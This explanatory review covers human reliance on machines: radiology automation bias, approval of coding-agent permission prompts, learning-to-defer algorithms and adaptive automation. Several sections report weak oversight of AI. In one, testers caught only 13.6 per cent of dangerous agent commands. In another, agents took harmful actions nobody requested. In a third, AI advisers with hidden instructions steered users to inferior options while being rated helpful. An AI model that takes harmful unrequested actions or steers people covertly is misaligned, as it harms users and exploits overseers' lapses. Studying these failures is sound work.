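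The tool's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. In the 14 healthy cases it wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent, meaning they correctly cleared more women than before. If readers had become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, they would have both missed cancers and cleared more women. The AI round always came second, so the order may have contributed. Alternatively, readers may have taken an unmarked image as a sign of health, which would make the tool's failures to mark a cancer more dangerous than its false alarms.

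Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with AI. These differences are small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at many of the same places but judged them differently. If so, a system that monitors where people look would miss much of the effect.

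### What approvals of coding agents show

Permission requests are a more repetitive kind of review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user to approve each command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents.

A high approval rate cannot show deference on its own, because most of the proposals may be sound. Let f be the share of proposals that are faulty, k the catch rate (the share of faulty proposals that a reviewer stops) and w the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects anyway. Then:

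approval rate = (1 − f)(1 − w) + f(1 − k)

Suppose reviewers never reject a sound proposal, so w is 0. The approval rate is then 97 per cent whether 3 per cent of proposals are faulty and reviewers catch all of them, or 30 per cent are faulty and reviewers catch a tenth of them. Anthropic infers from its figure that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

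The figure for plans shows that users can push back, though they may reject a plan only because they want something else. This might also help explain why they approve commands so easily. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A user who has just corrected the plan could feel that the commands need little attention, which is reasonable only if the agent sticks to the plan.

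Approval records also leave out commands for which users have turned off the prompts, so they miss some of the most deferential behaviour. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

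To measure directly how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command, while the automatic check that Anthropic was promoting as a replacement for prompts blocked 89 per cent.

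With so many testers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs only from about 11.5 to 15.7 per cent, so chance can't explain the low figure. Real users reject 3 per cent of prompts. If they caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate and rejected nothing else, 22 per cent of all commands would have to be dangerous. That is hard to believe, so most rejections probably have other reasons.

About 17 per cent of testers caught the dangerous command early in a session, and about 5 per cent caught it after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the low early rate is more striking because a long run of prompts could not yet have worn testers down. An allocator that only limited the number of prompts per session might bring the catch rate back to 17 per cent, which is still very low.

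The decline is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not state whether the vendor randomised when the command appeared or how many testers were in each group. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the apparent fatigue would be a difference between careful and careless people.

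The testers had no code, projects or customers of their own at stake, so they may have cared less than a developer would about a command that deletes files. They knew they were being evaluated, although not for what, which could have made them more careful or keener to finish the assigned work. Anthropic does not report how many would have recognised the command as dangerous if asked directly. The 13.6 per cent therefore reflects a combination of attention, knowledge and motivation. It is strong evidence that permission prompts can fail badly, but a poor estimate of how often an engineer would approve the same command on a live system.

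Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to justify making automatic checks the default, and the same announcement promotes longer autonomous work and higher output. This interest doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but the company chose the task, the dangerous commands and the comparison. Willison (2026), an independent developer commenting on the announcement, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about protecting against malicious instructions.

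Anthropic found a similar pattern in actual use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic checks. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own settings, so differences in the users or their work could explain some of the gap.

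### Following an agent when both answers are defensible

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured deference more directly in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They gave 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, an analysis to carry out with an AI coding agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of whether experts keep the important decisions when they hand the rest of the work to an agent.

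The analysts had to estimate whether an advisory programme helped the farms of a fictional cooperative, and then recommend expanding or ending it. This involved four choices with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case it could for that option. The analysts did not know that the agent's position had been assigned at random.

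On these four choices, the analysts picked the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The coin flip was unrelated to the quality of the options, so good proposals can't explain this result, though they might explain a 97 per cent approval rate. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

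The effect on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices partly determined that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Analysts who deferred to the agent were not necessarily wrong to do so, since both options were reasonable and they might have found its argument persuasive. The agent also seems to have improved the work. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 55 per cent of analyses done without AI and 6 per cent of those done with it. The trial shows that an agent can settle an expert's judgment calls, but it doesn't measure how often experts would let a harmful error through. The German site KIberblick's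 *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration probably doesn't explain an effect this large, but it might have affected the borderline results.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes another experiment, by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight, and in the financial decisions 79 to 87 per cent of participants still called them helpful. Professional reviewers may respond differently from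 people making unfamiliar choices alone, but these participants' satisfaction was clearly not a sign that the advice was good.

### Putting deference into the human-state model

Asking people how much they trust the machine is a poor way to estimate how readily they defer to it. IT之家 reports that in the October trial, neither stated trust in AI nor experience reliably predicted who would resist the agent. When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. A human-state model needs data on what people do when the machine is wrong.

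Estimating deference also requires knowing what the same people would do without the machine. Chen's readers caught 71 per cent of one group of cancers unaided and 39 per cent with a tool that had missed them, so 32 percentage points is a rough estimate of the harm from deference in those cases. If they had caught only 39 per cent unaided, the problem would have been skill. A designer could get a similar comparison by asking reviewers to record their own answers on a small random sample of cases before they see the machine's. The order matters because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, people are more likely to agree with an AI decision if they see it before forming their own.

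Deference and fatigue both tend to grow over a normal shift, so separating them requires some variation in the work. Fatigue was probably involved if a falling catch rate recovers after a break, but trust is the more likely cause if the rate stays low until the reviewer sees the machine make a mistake. HAAS uses assumed rates for how fast trust falls and recovers, but a real system would have to estimate both from its own reviewers.

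Job title and seniority are unreliable substitutes for such measurements. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their junior colleagues. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, likewise found that, among 20 professionals, experts more often broke a data-science task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, even though they completed less of the task. But experienced recruiters gained less than novices from a nearly perfect algorithm, because they kept overruling it. If an allocator routes every doubtful case to senior staff, they could therefore catch more of a poor machine's errors but introduce new ones when the machine is very good.

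## Training a system to decide which cases go to a person

A designer who can estimate how often a person errs still needs a rule for choosing who decides the next case. In the usual approach, called learning to defer, the machine either answers a case itself or hands it to a person, whose answer is final. In the standard version, the person does not see the machine's answer, so the method can account for fatigue but not for people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion.

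### The basic loss and the rule it implies

Earlier systems that could decline to answer had a fixed penalty for declining, so they passed on a case when their confidence was too low, regardless of who would handle it next. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the fixed penalty with one based on the error of the person who receives the case. Its example is a skin-cancer program that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. With a fixed penalty, the program would send all of these cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer.

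Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the loss that most later work builds on. Let x be the case, y the right answer, h(x) the machine's answer and m the person's. The system also learns a function r(x), which is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the machine keeps it. The loss is the expected share of final answers that are wrong:

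L = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so each case adds only the error of whoever decided it. Keeping a case costs the machine's chance of being wrong, and deferring it costs the person's. Choosing the smaller cost every time gives the optimal rule, which is to defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ the machine's probability for its most likely answer

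Low confidence alone is not a reason for a machine to defer to a person. A machine with 60 per cent confidence should keep the case if the person gets such cases right only 55 per cent of the time. The person can also be more accurate than the best possible machine, because they may know things missing from the machine's data, such as what the patient said that morning.

Developers cannot train a network on this loss directly, because a small change to the network usually leaves the count of errors unchanged and gives no hint of which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag get round this by treating "defer" as one more label. The network gives a probability to every label, including that one, and training minimises

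loss = −log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

This loss rewards the network for putting probability on the right answer and, whenever the person got the case right, on deferring. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimizing it gives the same decisions as the optimal rule. Suppose that, for some kind of scan, the machine's best label is right 70 per cent of the time and the person is right 80 per cent of the time. A network that minimizes the loss gives the label a probability of 0.70/1.80 = 0.39 and deferring a probability of 0.80/1.80 = 0.44, so the scan goes to the person.

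The same training also changes which cases the machine handles well. In an example that Mozannar and Sontag constructed, the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple machine that has to learn both groups learns neither well. If it learns together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one. This is efficient while the expert stays alert, but if the expert tires, the machine that should take over is weakest on the cases it left to the expert.

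A designer can also penalize the system for using the person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows a fixed penalty for each consultation, added to the penalty for the expert's errors. With a consultation penalty of 0.05, an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time would receive only cases on which the machine is right 75 per cent of the time or less. But the penalty does not grow with the number of consultations, and the expert's accuracy is fixed too.

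### Letting the person's accuracy change

Mou and colleagues add time to the rule by making the person's accuracy on a case depend on the time t. They leave the machine's side of the comparison unchanged, since a program classifies a scan as accurately at five o'clock as at nine.

Tracking how long a person has been working changes who should get a case only if the person's accuracy crosses the machine's at some point. If an expert's accuracy falls from 95 to 88 per cent and the machine's is 80 per cent, the expert should still get the case. A measurable decline is therefore not enough to justify a fatigue-aware allocator. Such an allocator might change very few decisions for the English screening experts, who found cancers at a roughly steady rate over 200 readings.

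The rule also assumes that people tire with time, whatever the allocator does. If they tire from handling cases instead, each deferral makes them a little less accurate on later cases, so the best choice depends on the cases still to come.

### FALCON's state, fatigue curve and reward

Zhang and colleagues built this dependence into FALCON by describing the session as a constrained Markov decision process, which models a series of choices where each choice affects the situation at the next one, with a limit on some running total. A session has L cases, which arrive one at a time. The state consists of the current case and n, the number of cases the person has handled so far. Because n does not change when the machine handles a case, the model assumes that the person neither tires nor recovers during that time. The allocator earns one point for each correct final answer.

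The person's accuracy w depends only on n. It rises during a warm-up that ends at case a, then falls along an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve whose midpoint is at case b:

- warm-up (n ≤ a): w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) · (n/a)²
- fatigue (n > a): w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(n − b)])

The constant k sets how steep the fall is. In the example that runs from 90 per cent up to 100 and then down towards 70, k is 0.1. The warm-up takes the first 5 per cent of the session, and the midpoint of the fall comes 37.5 per cent of the way through. In a session of 200 cases, a is therefore 10 and b is 75.

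| Cases the person has handled | Accuracy on the next case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 75 | 85% |
| 82 | 80% |
| 120 | 70% |

A machine that is right 80 per cent of the time becomes more accurate than this person after about 82 cases. Over all 200 cases, the person alone would average about 81 per cent and the machine alone 80. Giving the person the first 82 cases and the machine the other 118 raises the average to about 86 per cent. An allocator that used only the person's overall average would send them every case, because 81 is more than 80, and accuracy would be about five points lower.

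### Why a far-sighted allocator saves the person for hard cases

Now suppose the 200 cases alternate between easy ones, which the machine gets right 90 per cent of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 60 per cent of the time. The person's accuracy follows the same curve on both.

A short-sighted allocator compares the person's accuracy with the machine's on the current case and ignores the rest of the session. On easy cases, the person starts out as accurate as the machine and soon becomes more accurate, so the allocator sends them everything until their accuracy drops below 90 per cent, after 69 cases. It then sends them only the 66 remaining hard cases. The person handles 135 cases in total and gets only about 72 per cent of the last 50 right. The expected total for the person and machine together is about 175 correct answers.

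A far-sighted allocator gives the machine every easy case from the start, even while the person would be more accurate on those cases. The person then handles 100 hard cases at an average accuracy of 92 per cent, and the expected number of correct decisions rises to about 182.

This works because, in FALCON's model, the number of right answers a person gives depends only on how many cases they take, not on which cases they are or when they arrive. However many cases the person takes, then, it is best if they are the ones the machine is most likely to get wrong. FALCON receives one case at a time and cannot sort the session in advance, so it has to estimate whether the current case is hard enough to use one of the person's good answers on. It learns to do this by reinforcement learning, here trial and error over many simulated sessions. Training discounts later answers by 1 per cent per case,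 so a right answer 100 cases ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as one now. The trained allocator therefore gives somewhat less weight to later cases than the ideal one in the example.

Without limits, an allocator that maximises accuracy might send the person far more or far fewer cases than an organisation can accept. Zhang and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases the person handles. To have the system decide about 40 per cent of cases, for example, they require the person to take between 55 and 65 per cent. If the person's share exceeds the upper limit during training, a penalty on deferring grows until the share falls back. Another penalty grows when the share drops below the lower limit.

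Both limits apply to the expected number of human cases across sessions. A single session can exceed the upper limit, so that limit does not cap anyone's daily workload. An employer who wants such a cap has to impose it separately, as a rule that the trained allocator cannot trade off against other goals.

### FALCON's results

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, with simulated experts whose fatigue curves they drew at random from fixed ranges. They measured accuracy at every level of coverage, from a person deciding everything to the machine deciding everything, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. This area is roughly the average accuracy across those levels.

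| Images | FALCON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cifar100 (everyday objects, 100 classes) | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K (emotions conveyed by photographs) | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone (collagen fibres under a microscope) | 86.1 | 84.6 |

The gain depends on how badly people tire. On Cifar100, with every method trained on the fatigue pattern it would be tested on, FALCON led the best rival by 0.8 points when the simulated expert stayed above 80 per cent accuracy. The lead grew to 3.8 points under what Zhang and colleagues call normal fatigue, and to 5.0 when the expert's accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to below 50 within 80 cases. With the steady expert, splitting the cases between the expert and the AI was no better than giving them all to one of the two.

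In FALCON's equations, the number of cases a person gets right depends only on how many they take, which complicates the explanation for its lead. Timing cannot give one method an advantage over another if both give the person the same number of cases in each session. At equal coverage, the lead must come from choosing better cases for the machine to keep, spreading human cases more evenly across sessions, or using a more accurate machine. Zhang and colleagues credit the combination of the fatigue model and sequential training. The training clearly matters, because when they added FALCON's memory network to an older method without that training, accuracy improved at high coverage but fell at low coverage. A comparison with the same machine and the same number of human cases in every session would show how much the fatigue model adds.

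The simulated people's accuracy also falls sharply with fatigue, on Cifar100 from between 70 and 90 per cent at the start towards 40 to 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues present one test as a validation against real behaviour, using a 1997 mammography study by Cowley and Gale in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings. But no radiologist took part in the test, which used those figures to set the accuracy of another simulated expert classifying colon tissue. Converting recall rates into accuracy is also doubtful, because a single accuracy figure cannot represent a stricter threshold for recall.

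FALCON treats every case as equally tiring, but the policy it recommends saves the person for hard cases. If those are more tiring, a fatigue curve measured on ordinary mixed work will overestimate how long the person lasts. The simulated expert is also as accurate on hard cases as on easy ones, which further exaggerates the policy's benefits. And because the model includes no recovery within a session, scheduling a break has no benefit in it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the system with people, and plan to let fatigue vary with case difficulty.

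### Following a person's recent answers

FALCON needs only a count of cases when it is running, so it cannot detect that today's radiologist slept badly. Mou and colleagues designed expert-drift-adapted learning to defer (EDA-L2D) to detect such changes. A recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, receives the current case and whether the person's last checked answer was right. It then compares deferring to the person with assigning each possible label, as in the standard method. EDA-L2D does not assume that the person's accuracy follows any particular curve.

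For the main test, Mou and colleagues took three of the 18 CIFAR-10H workers whose accuracy had dropped by more than 10 points. They smoothed each worker's record into a curve of 50 steps and trained the system with simulated experts who followed these curves. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct. The baseline is an ordinary deferral system that ignores time.

| Worker's pattern | Ordinary deferral | EDA-L2D | EDA-L2D without feedback |
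|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a sharp decline | 90.4 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Brief collapse, then recovery | 91.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Improvement, then a late decline | 93.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

The gains remained when Mou and colleagues replaced the simulated answers with the workers' actual ones. They were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although with 200 answers per worker the smallest could be due to chance. Of these tests, this one comes closest to real human behaviour, but the workers had given their answers years earlier, so the allocator's decisions could not affect how tired they were.

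The last column shows that feedback on the person's answers hardly mattered. Withholding it worsened results by at most 0.36 points, because the system had learned the worker's timetable in training and was tested on the same one. A simpler version with no feedback and a separate deferral setting for each of the 50 steps did about as well. An allocator that knows when a particular person usually tires can therefore get most of the benefit from timing alone, but it would have no such timetable for a new employee.

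Feedback became more useful when the worker departed from the pattern. Mou and colleagues lowered the worker's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, without retraining the system. During the dip, feedback added between 0.2 and 0.6 points, depending on the worker, which only partly made up for the unexpected drop. For the worker with the brief collapse, the system's lead over ordinary deferral shrank from 2.2 points to 0.7.

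The system can also make results worse in conditions it wasn't trained on. When Mou and colleagues ran the sessions ten steps longer than in training and made the third worker 10 points less accurate than expected, EDA-L2D did 1.6 points worse than the method that ignores time. Shifts often overrun, and people are likely to be more tired than usual when they do.

Performance also improved on other material, but under stronger assumptions. On chest X-rays, with drift amplified in what Mou and colleagues call a stress test, a standard score for ranking sick patients above healthy ones rose from 0.79 to 0.84 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). On abusive tweets, with three invented patterns of drift, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

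### Applying rules before the learner chooses

Both FALCON and EDA-L2D learn who should decide from the training data, apart from FALCON's limits on total use. An organisation may want to fix some of these assignments in advance. In HAAS, Pelechano and colleagues put a layer of fixed rules in front of the learner, so it can choose only among the options the rules allow.

HAAS begins by scoring each piece of work from 0 to 1 on how repetitive, technical, creative and ambiguous it is, and on how much it involves dealing with people. The rules then run in order of priority, and the first one that matches wins. A rule can give the work to a person outright, as with regulatory reviews, or require one of the five settings between human-only and machine-only work. Another kind of rule stops the machine from acting alone when the task is too risky or when a score called the autonomy budget is too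 low:

budget = 0.45 × experience + 0.25 × process maturity + 0.30 × (1 − risk)

With experience of 0.5, maturity of 0.6 and risk of 0.5, the budget is 0.525. The machine may work alone under the light version of the rules, which requires 0.45, but a person has to be involved under the moderate version, which requires 0.58.

If the rules allow more than one option, a contextual bandit chooses between them. It tries an option, receives a score for that option alone, and comes to favour options that have scored well on similar work. Fatigue lowers the score, so the bandit can learn that some assignments tire people. Unlike FALCON, it does not plan ahead, so it could make the short-sighted allocator's mistake of tiring a rested person with easy work. Pelechano and colleagues chose it because it is simple to audit and needs no model of how one assignment affects the next.

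Each simulation covered one person and one machine over eight work cycles and was repeated with 30 random seeds. The table shows how costs and the person's fatigue, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed as the rules became stricter.

| Rules | Software: cost per feature | Software: fatigue | Manufacturing: cost per batch | Manufacturing: fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €161 | 0.73 | €147 | 0.93 |
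| Light | €162 | 0.74 | €145 | 0.91 |
| Moderate | €185 | 0.74 | €151 | 0.89 |
| Strong | €199 | 0.76 | €139 | 0.84 |
| Very strong | €244 | 0.96 | €145 | 0.89 |

In software, stricter rules raised cost and fatigue. In manufacturing, the strong rules gave the lowest cost and the lowest fatigue. Pelechano and colleagues attribute this to supervised work reducing the operator's load. Having no rules was cheapest in four of the eight scenarios, and the strong rules were cheapest in the other four. When they doubled the length of the runs to 16 cycles, the moderate rules did better than no rules in both standard scenarios, perhaps because the learner had time to find good options among those the rules still allowed. These results suggest that an organisation should test how strict to make its rules for each kind of work, though the euro amounts mean little outside the simulation.

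The rules mostly turned work that the machine did alone into work that a person checked. In software, the machine's solo share fell from 56 per cent with no rules to zero under the strong ones, while supervised work rose from 17 to 88 per cent. But a task still counts as supervised when fatigue reduces the person's share of it. HAAS lowers that share as fatigue rises above 0.65, down to a minimum of 10 per cent. For analysing defects in manufactured parts, its formula gives a rested supervisor about 22 per cent of the work, but only about 12 per cent at a fatigue of 0.84, the level in the strong-rules manufacturing runs. The simulation also cannot show whether a tired supervisor would notice a fault, because it has no catch rate. It combines the person's and the machine's contributions into a quality score and adds a bonus for working together.

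Leaving people out scored best in all eight scenarios. In the standard software scenario, the machine alone cost €155 per cycle and produced slightly better work than the best learned arrangement that included a person, which cost €646. Well-being had a 40 per cent weight in the learner's score, but this did little to keep people involved because an idle person is not tired.

The result follows largely from what Pelechano and colleagues assumed. They priced an hour of software work at €50 for the person and €2 for the machine, and average quality was 0.17 for a person working alone and 0.51 for the machine. The long-term harm of excluding people hardly affects the result, since removing skill loss from the model changed almost nothing over eight cycles. A designer who wants people to keep a role has to require it through rules or limits, because this objective will not produce it.

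### Knowing which human answers were right

All three methods depend on someone judging the quality of past decisions, though they need the information at different times.

| Method | Needed for training | Needed while running |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | The right answer to every case, and a range of plausible fatigue curves | The number of cases the person has handled |
| EDA-L2D | The right answer and the person's answer at every step | Whether recent human answers were right, if available |
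| HAAS | A quality score for each finished task | The same score, because it learns as it works |

In a simulation, the program holds the right answers and generates the human ones, so getting both takes no extra work. Real records seldom contain both. Mou and colleagues had to simulate their experts because none of their datasets had a person's answer for every training case. CIFAR-10H has human answers only for the test pictures, and the X-ray and tweet collections do not follow individual experts over time.

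Once a system is running, even the feedback on deferred cases depends on someone checking them later. Mou and colleagues expect this feedback to be late, wrong or missing at times, and in their tests delay reduced its value the most. For the worker with the sharp decline, delivering outcomes every ten steps cut the value of feedback from 0.36 points to 0.15, while reversing 30 per cent of the outcomes at random cut it to 0.27. The English screening team traced missed cancers over three years, a much longer delay than ten steps.

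In many jobs, nobody produces an independent answer, because the person's decision becomes the official record. A system trained on that record would treat the person as always right, so it could never detect that they were tired.

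## Shifting work between people and robots during a task

Deferral systems assign whole cases, so a person and a machine rarely take over from each other halfway through one. In a cockpit or on an assembly line, control can shift between them during a task. Researchers call this adaptive automation if the system triggers the change, and adaptable automation if the person does. An autopilot might steer while the pilot deals with a warning, then return control.

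The system has to return work to the operator as well as take it away. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range, because too little work can be as dangerous as too much.

### What triggers a change

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | The pilot takes back a task after 40 minutes of automation | Ignores how the individual is doing |
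| Critical event | An aircraft climbs by itself when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted | Leaves no time to prepare anyone |
| Measured performance | The machine takes over when the person misses too many signals | Responds only after mistakes, and someone has to know the right answers |
| Physiological signal | The machine takes over when heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | The signal also changes for reasons unrelated to the work |
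| Model's prediction | The machine takes over when a running estimate of workload reaches a limit | Depends on assumptions that may not fit this person |

A trigger based on workload can also make the system switch back and forth. Suppose the machine takes over a task when the operator's workload passes 70 on a 100-point scale, and returns it when workload drops below 70. An operator at 75 loses a task worth 20 points, drops to 55, gets the task back and is at 75 again. Setting the return threshold at 45 breaks the cycle, because workload after the return is then at most 65, too low to trigger another takeover. *What to Automate* (2013) warns that changing the level of automation can temporarily lower the operator's performance, which is a reason to avoid needless switches.

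### Returning a task to manual control

A flight-simulator experiment provides direct evidence that people supervise a machine better after doing its job for a while. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), an automatic routine managed the engine during three 30-minute sessions, in a set-up much like that of the 1993 complacency experiment.

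In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, after 40 minutes of automation. In another, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took over. The engine task stayed automated throughout for the control groups. Every group detected few failures in the first 40 minutes, but after the ten manual minutes the first two groups detected significantly more.

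The participants may have relearned how the engine display behaves, or the change of activity may have made them more alert. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the control groups had no interruption, and Mackworth's observers recovered after only a telephone call. The difference matters to designers because interrupting a person takes much less effort than having them do the work.

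The fixed timetable is easier to copy than the performance-based version, which needs a running count of the failures each person has missed. That count is simple to get in a simulator but hard to get in a workplace.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) draws the wider lesson from the 1996 experiment that automating a task leaves the operator to monitor it. The paper considers this especially problematic when others still hold the operator responsible for the outcome.

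### Triggers based on brain and heart signals

Measured performance changes only after a person has missed something, so researchers have tried to detect overload and inattention from physiological signals. In one experiment, 36 people performed a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. In one group, each participant's own EEG triggered the switches. Each member of a second group got the same sequence of switches as a partner in the first, regardless of their own brain activity. A third group got a random sequence. Switches triggered by a participant's own EEG improved performance, which suggests that the timing helped and not just the variety.

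A trigger based on fatigue needs a detector, which developers have to train on examples of people labeled as tired or rested. In *Sex Parity in Cognitive Fatigue Model Development for Effective Human-Robot Collaboration*, Kalatzis, Hopko and colleagues (2022) found that heart rate was the most useful signal, but that detectors trained on people's own reports of fatigue were less accurate for women, probably because men and women report fatigue differently. An allocator that relied on such a detector would mistime relief more often for women than for men.

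### Scheduling a team of people and robots

When people and a robot share a workspace, their work also has to be scheduled, because they must take turns with stations and parts. In *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) studied this on a small laboratory assembly line. A participant worked with a mobile robot and an experimenter playing a colleague to fetch and assemble eight kits of Lego parts. The robot could fetch kits but not assemble them. Only one team member could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

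A program called Tercio planned the work from the time each team member needed for each task. It looks for the division of tasks that minimizes the busiest member's total time, then puts the tasks in order while checking the deadlines. It repeats this with other divisions and keeps the best schedule it finds. The calculation includes only time, not how well the kits are assembled.

The first experiment tested situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In one group, participants assigned all the tasks. In the second, they chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned everything. Everyone had three minutes to review the plan. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped it without warning and asked participants what each team member was doing and had already done. The table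 shows the average number of mistakes in their answers.

| Who assigned the tasks | Mistakes about current tasks | Mistakes about completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

With 20 participants, only two of these differences were statistically significant. When the robot assigned every task, people answered questions about current tasks less well than when they shared the assigning with it, and questions about completed tasks less well than when they assigned everything themselves. Participants who had assigned every task were more confident about the team's current work than those who had shared the assigning, even though those who shared it answered at least as well. How much people think they know would therefore be a poor basis for deciding when to hand them control.

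The experiment ended with the questions, so nobody had to take over from a failed robot. It measured what people knew, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would have coped.

Two further experiments, with 18 participants each, varied which tasks people got and how busy they were. In the first, people preferred a robot that gave them the kind of task they liked, but their ratings of the team also tended to rise with the amount of work they had. In the second, Gombolay and colleagues separated the two influences by comparing schedules that took about the same time but gave the participant either a typical amount of work or roughly half as much. Participants rated the team more favourably when they were busier and when they got their preferred tasks. When both were true, they were more convinced that the team had finished in the least possible time, although it had been no faster.

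Participants worked for only a few minutes in each trial, so their dislike of idleness may not hold over a factory shift. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that workers with chronic fatigue might prefer more idle time.

### What a fast schedule does to the person

In the last of these experiments, the team would finish at about the same time whether the person did twice as much work or half as much. A scheduler that scores plans only by completion time would rate the two about equally, even though one leaves the person idle.

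In some jobs, the fastest plan leaves the person idle. Suppose a robot fits a part in 40 seconds and a person in 60, and only one of them can use the workbench at a time. The fastest plan for 90 parts gives them all to the robot and takes an hour, while the person watches. Giving the person every tenth part adds three minutes.

Suppose also that the robot fits one part in ten badly, while the person fits every part well. Someone who only watches misses half of the robot's faults, and someone who regularly does some of the fitting misses a quarter. The fast plan lets through 4.5 faults on average, and the slower plan about 2. The slower plan is better if each missed fault takes more than about 73 seconds to fix, but a scheduler that counts only fitting time will never choose it.

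On other lines the robot sets the pace. A robot that delivers a part every 40 seconds suits a person who needs 38. If the person slows by 10 per cent as they tire, they fall behind by 1.8 seconds per part, or nearly three minutes over 90 parts. They can catch up by checking less, which looks like an improvement if only completion time is measured.

Gombolay and colleagues timed their participants in a training round, so the times reflect how fast people work when fresh. Tercio replans when the work exceeds its time limits, but it cannot distinguish fatigue from other causes of delay.

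Sudden handovers are also a problem, because someone who has been watching must notice that control has returned, work out what the machine was doing and predict what comes next before acting. Gombolay and colleagues cite work by Endsley and Kaber in which more automation improved performance while it worked, but left people performing much worse once it failed. If a schedule assumes that people can take over instantly, this problem stays hidden until something goes wrong.

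Brief, predictable handovers seem to be easier. In 2021, researchers at Texas A&M University published an experiment in which 16 engineering students used a joystick to guide a robot arm as it polished metal along an S-shaped path. With low assistance, the student steered the whole way. With high assistance, an automatic system steered through the two bends, and a blue box on the screen showed when it was active. Control therefore switched between the student and the automatic system four times in a run of about a minute. Each student used both levels in two sessions, one of which began with an hour-long memory test designed to cause mental fatigue.

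High assistance halved the average deviation from the path, from 0.8 to 0.4 centimetres, and raised speed by about 6 per cent. Fatigue lowered speed by about 1 per cent and had no significant effect on accuracy. Students reported feeling less tired with high assistance, but also less alert and engaged. Their overall score for situation awareness fell from 19.6 to 18.3, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

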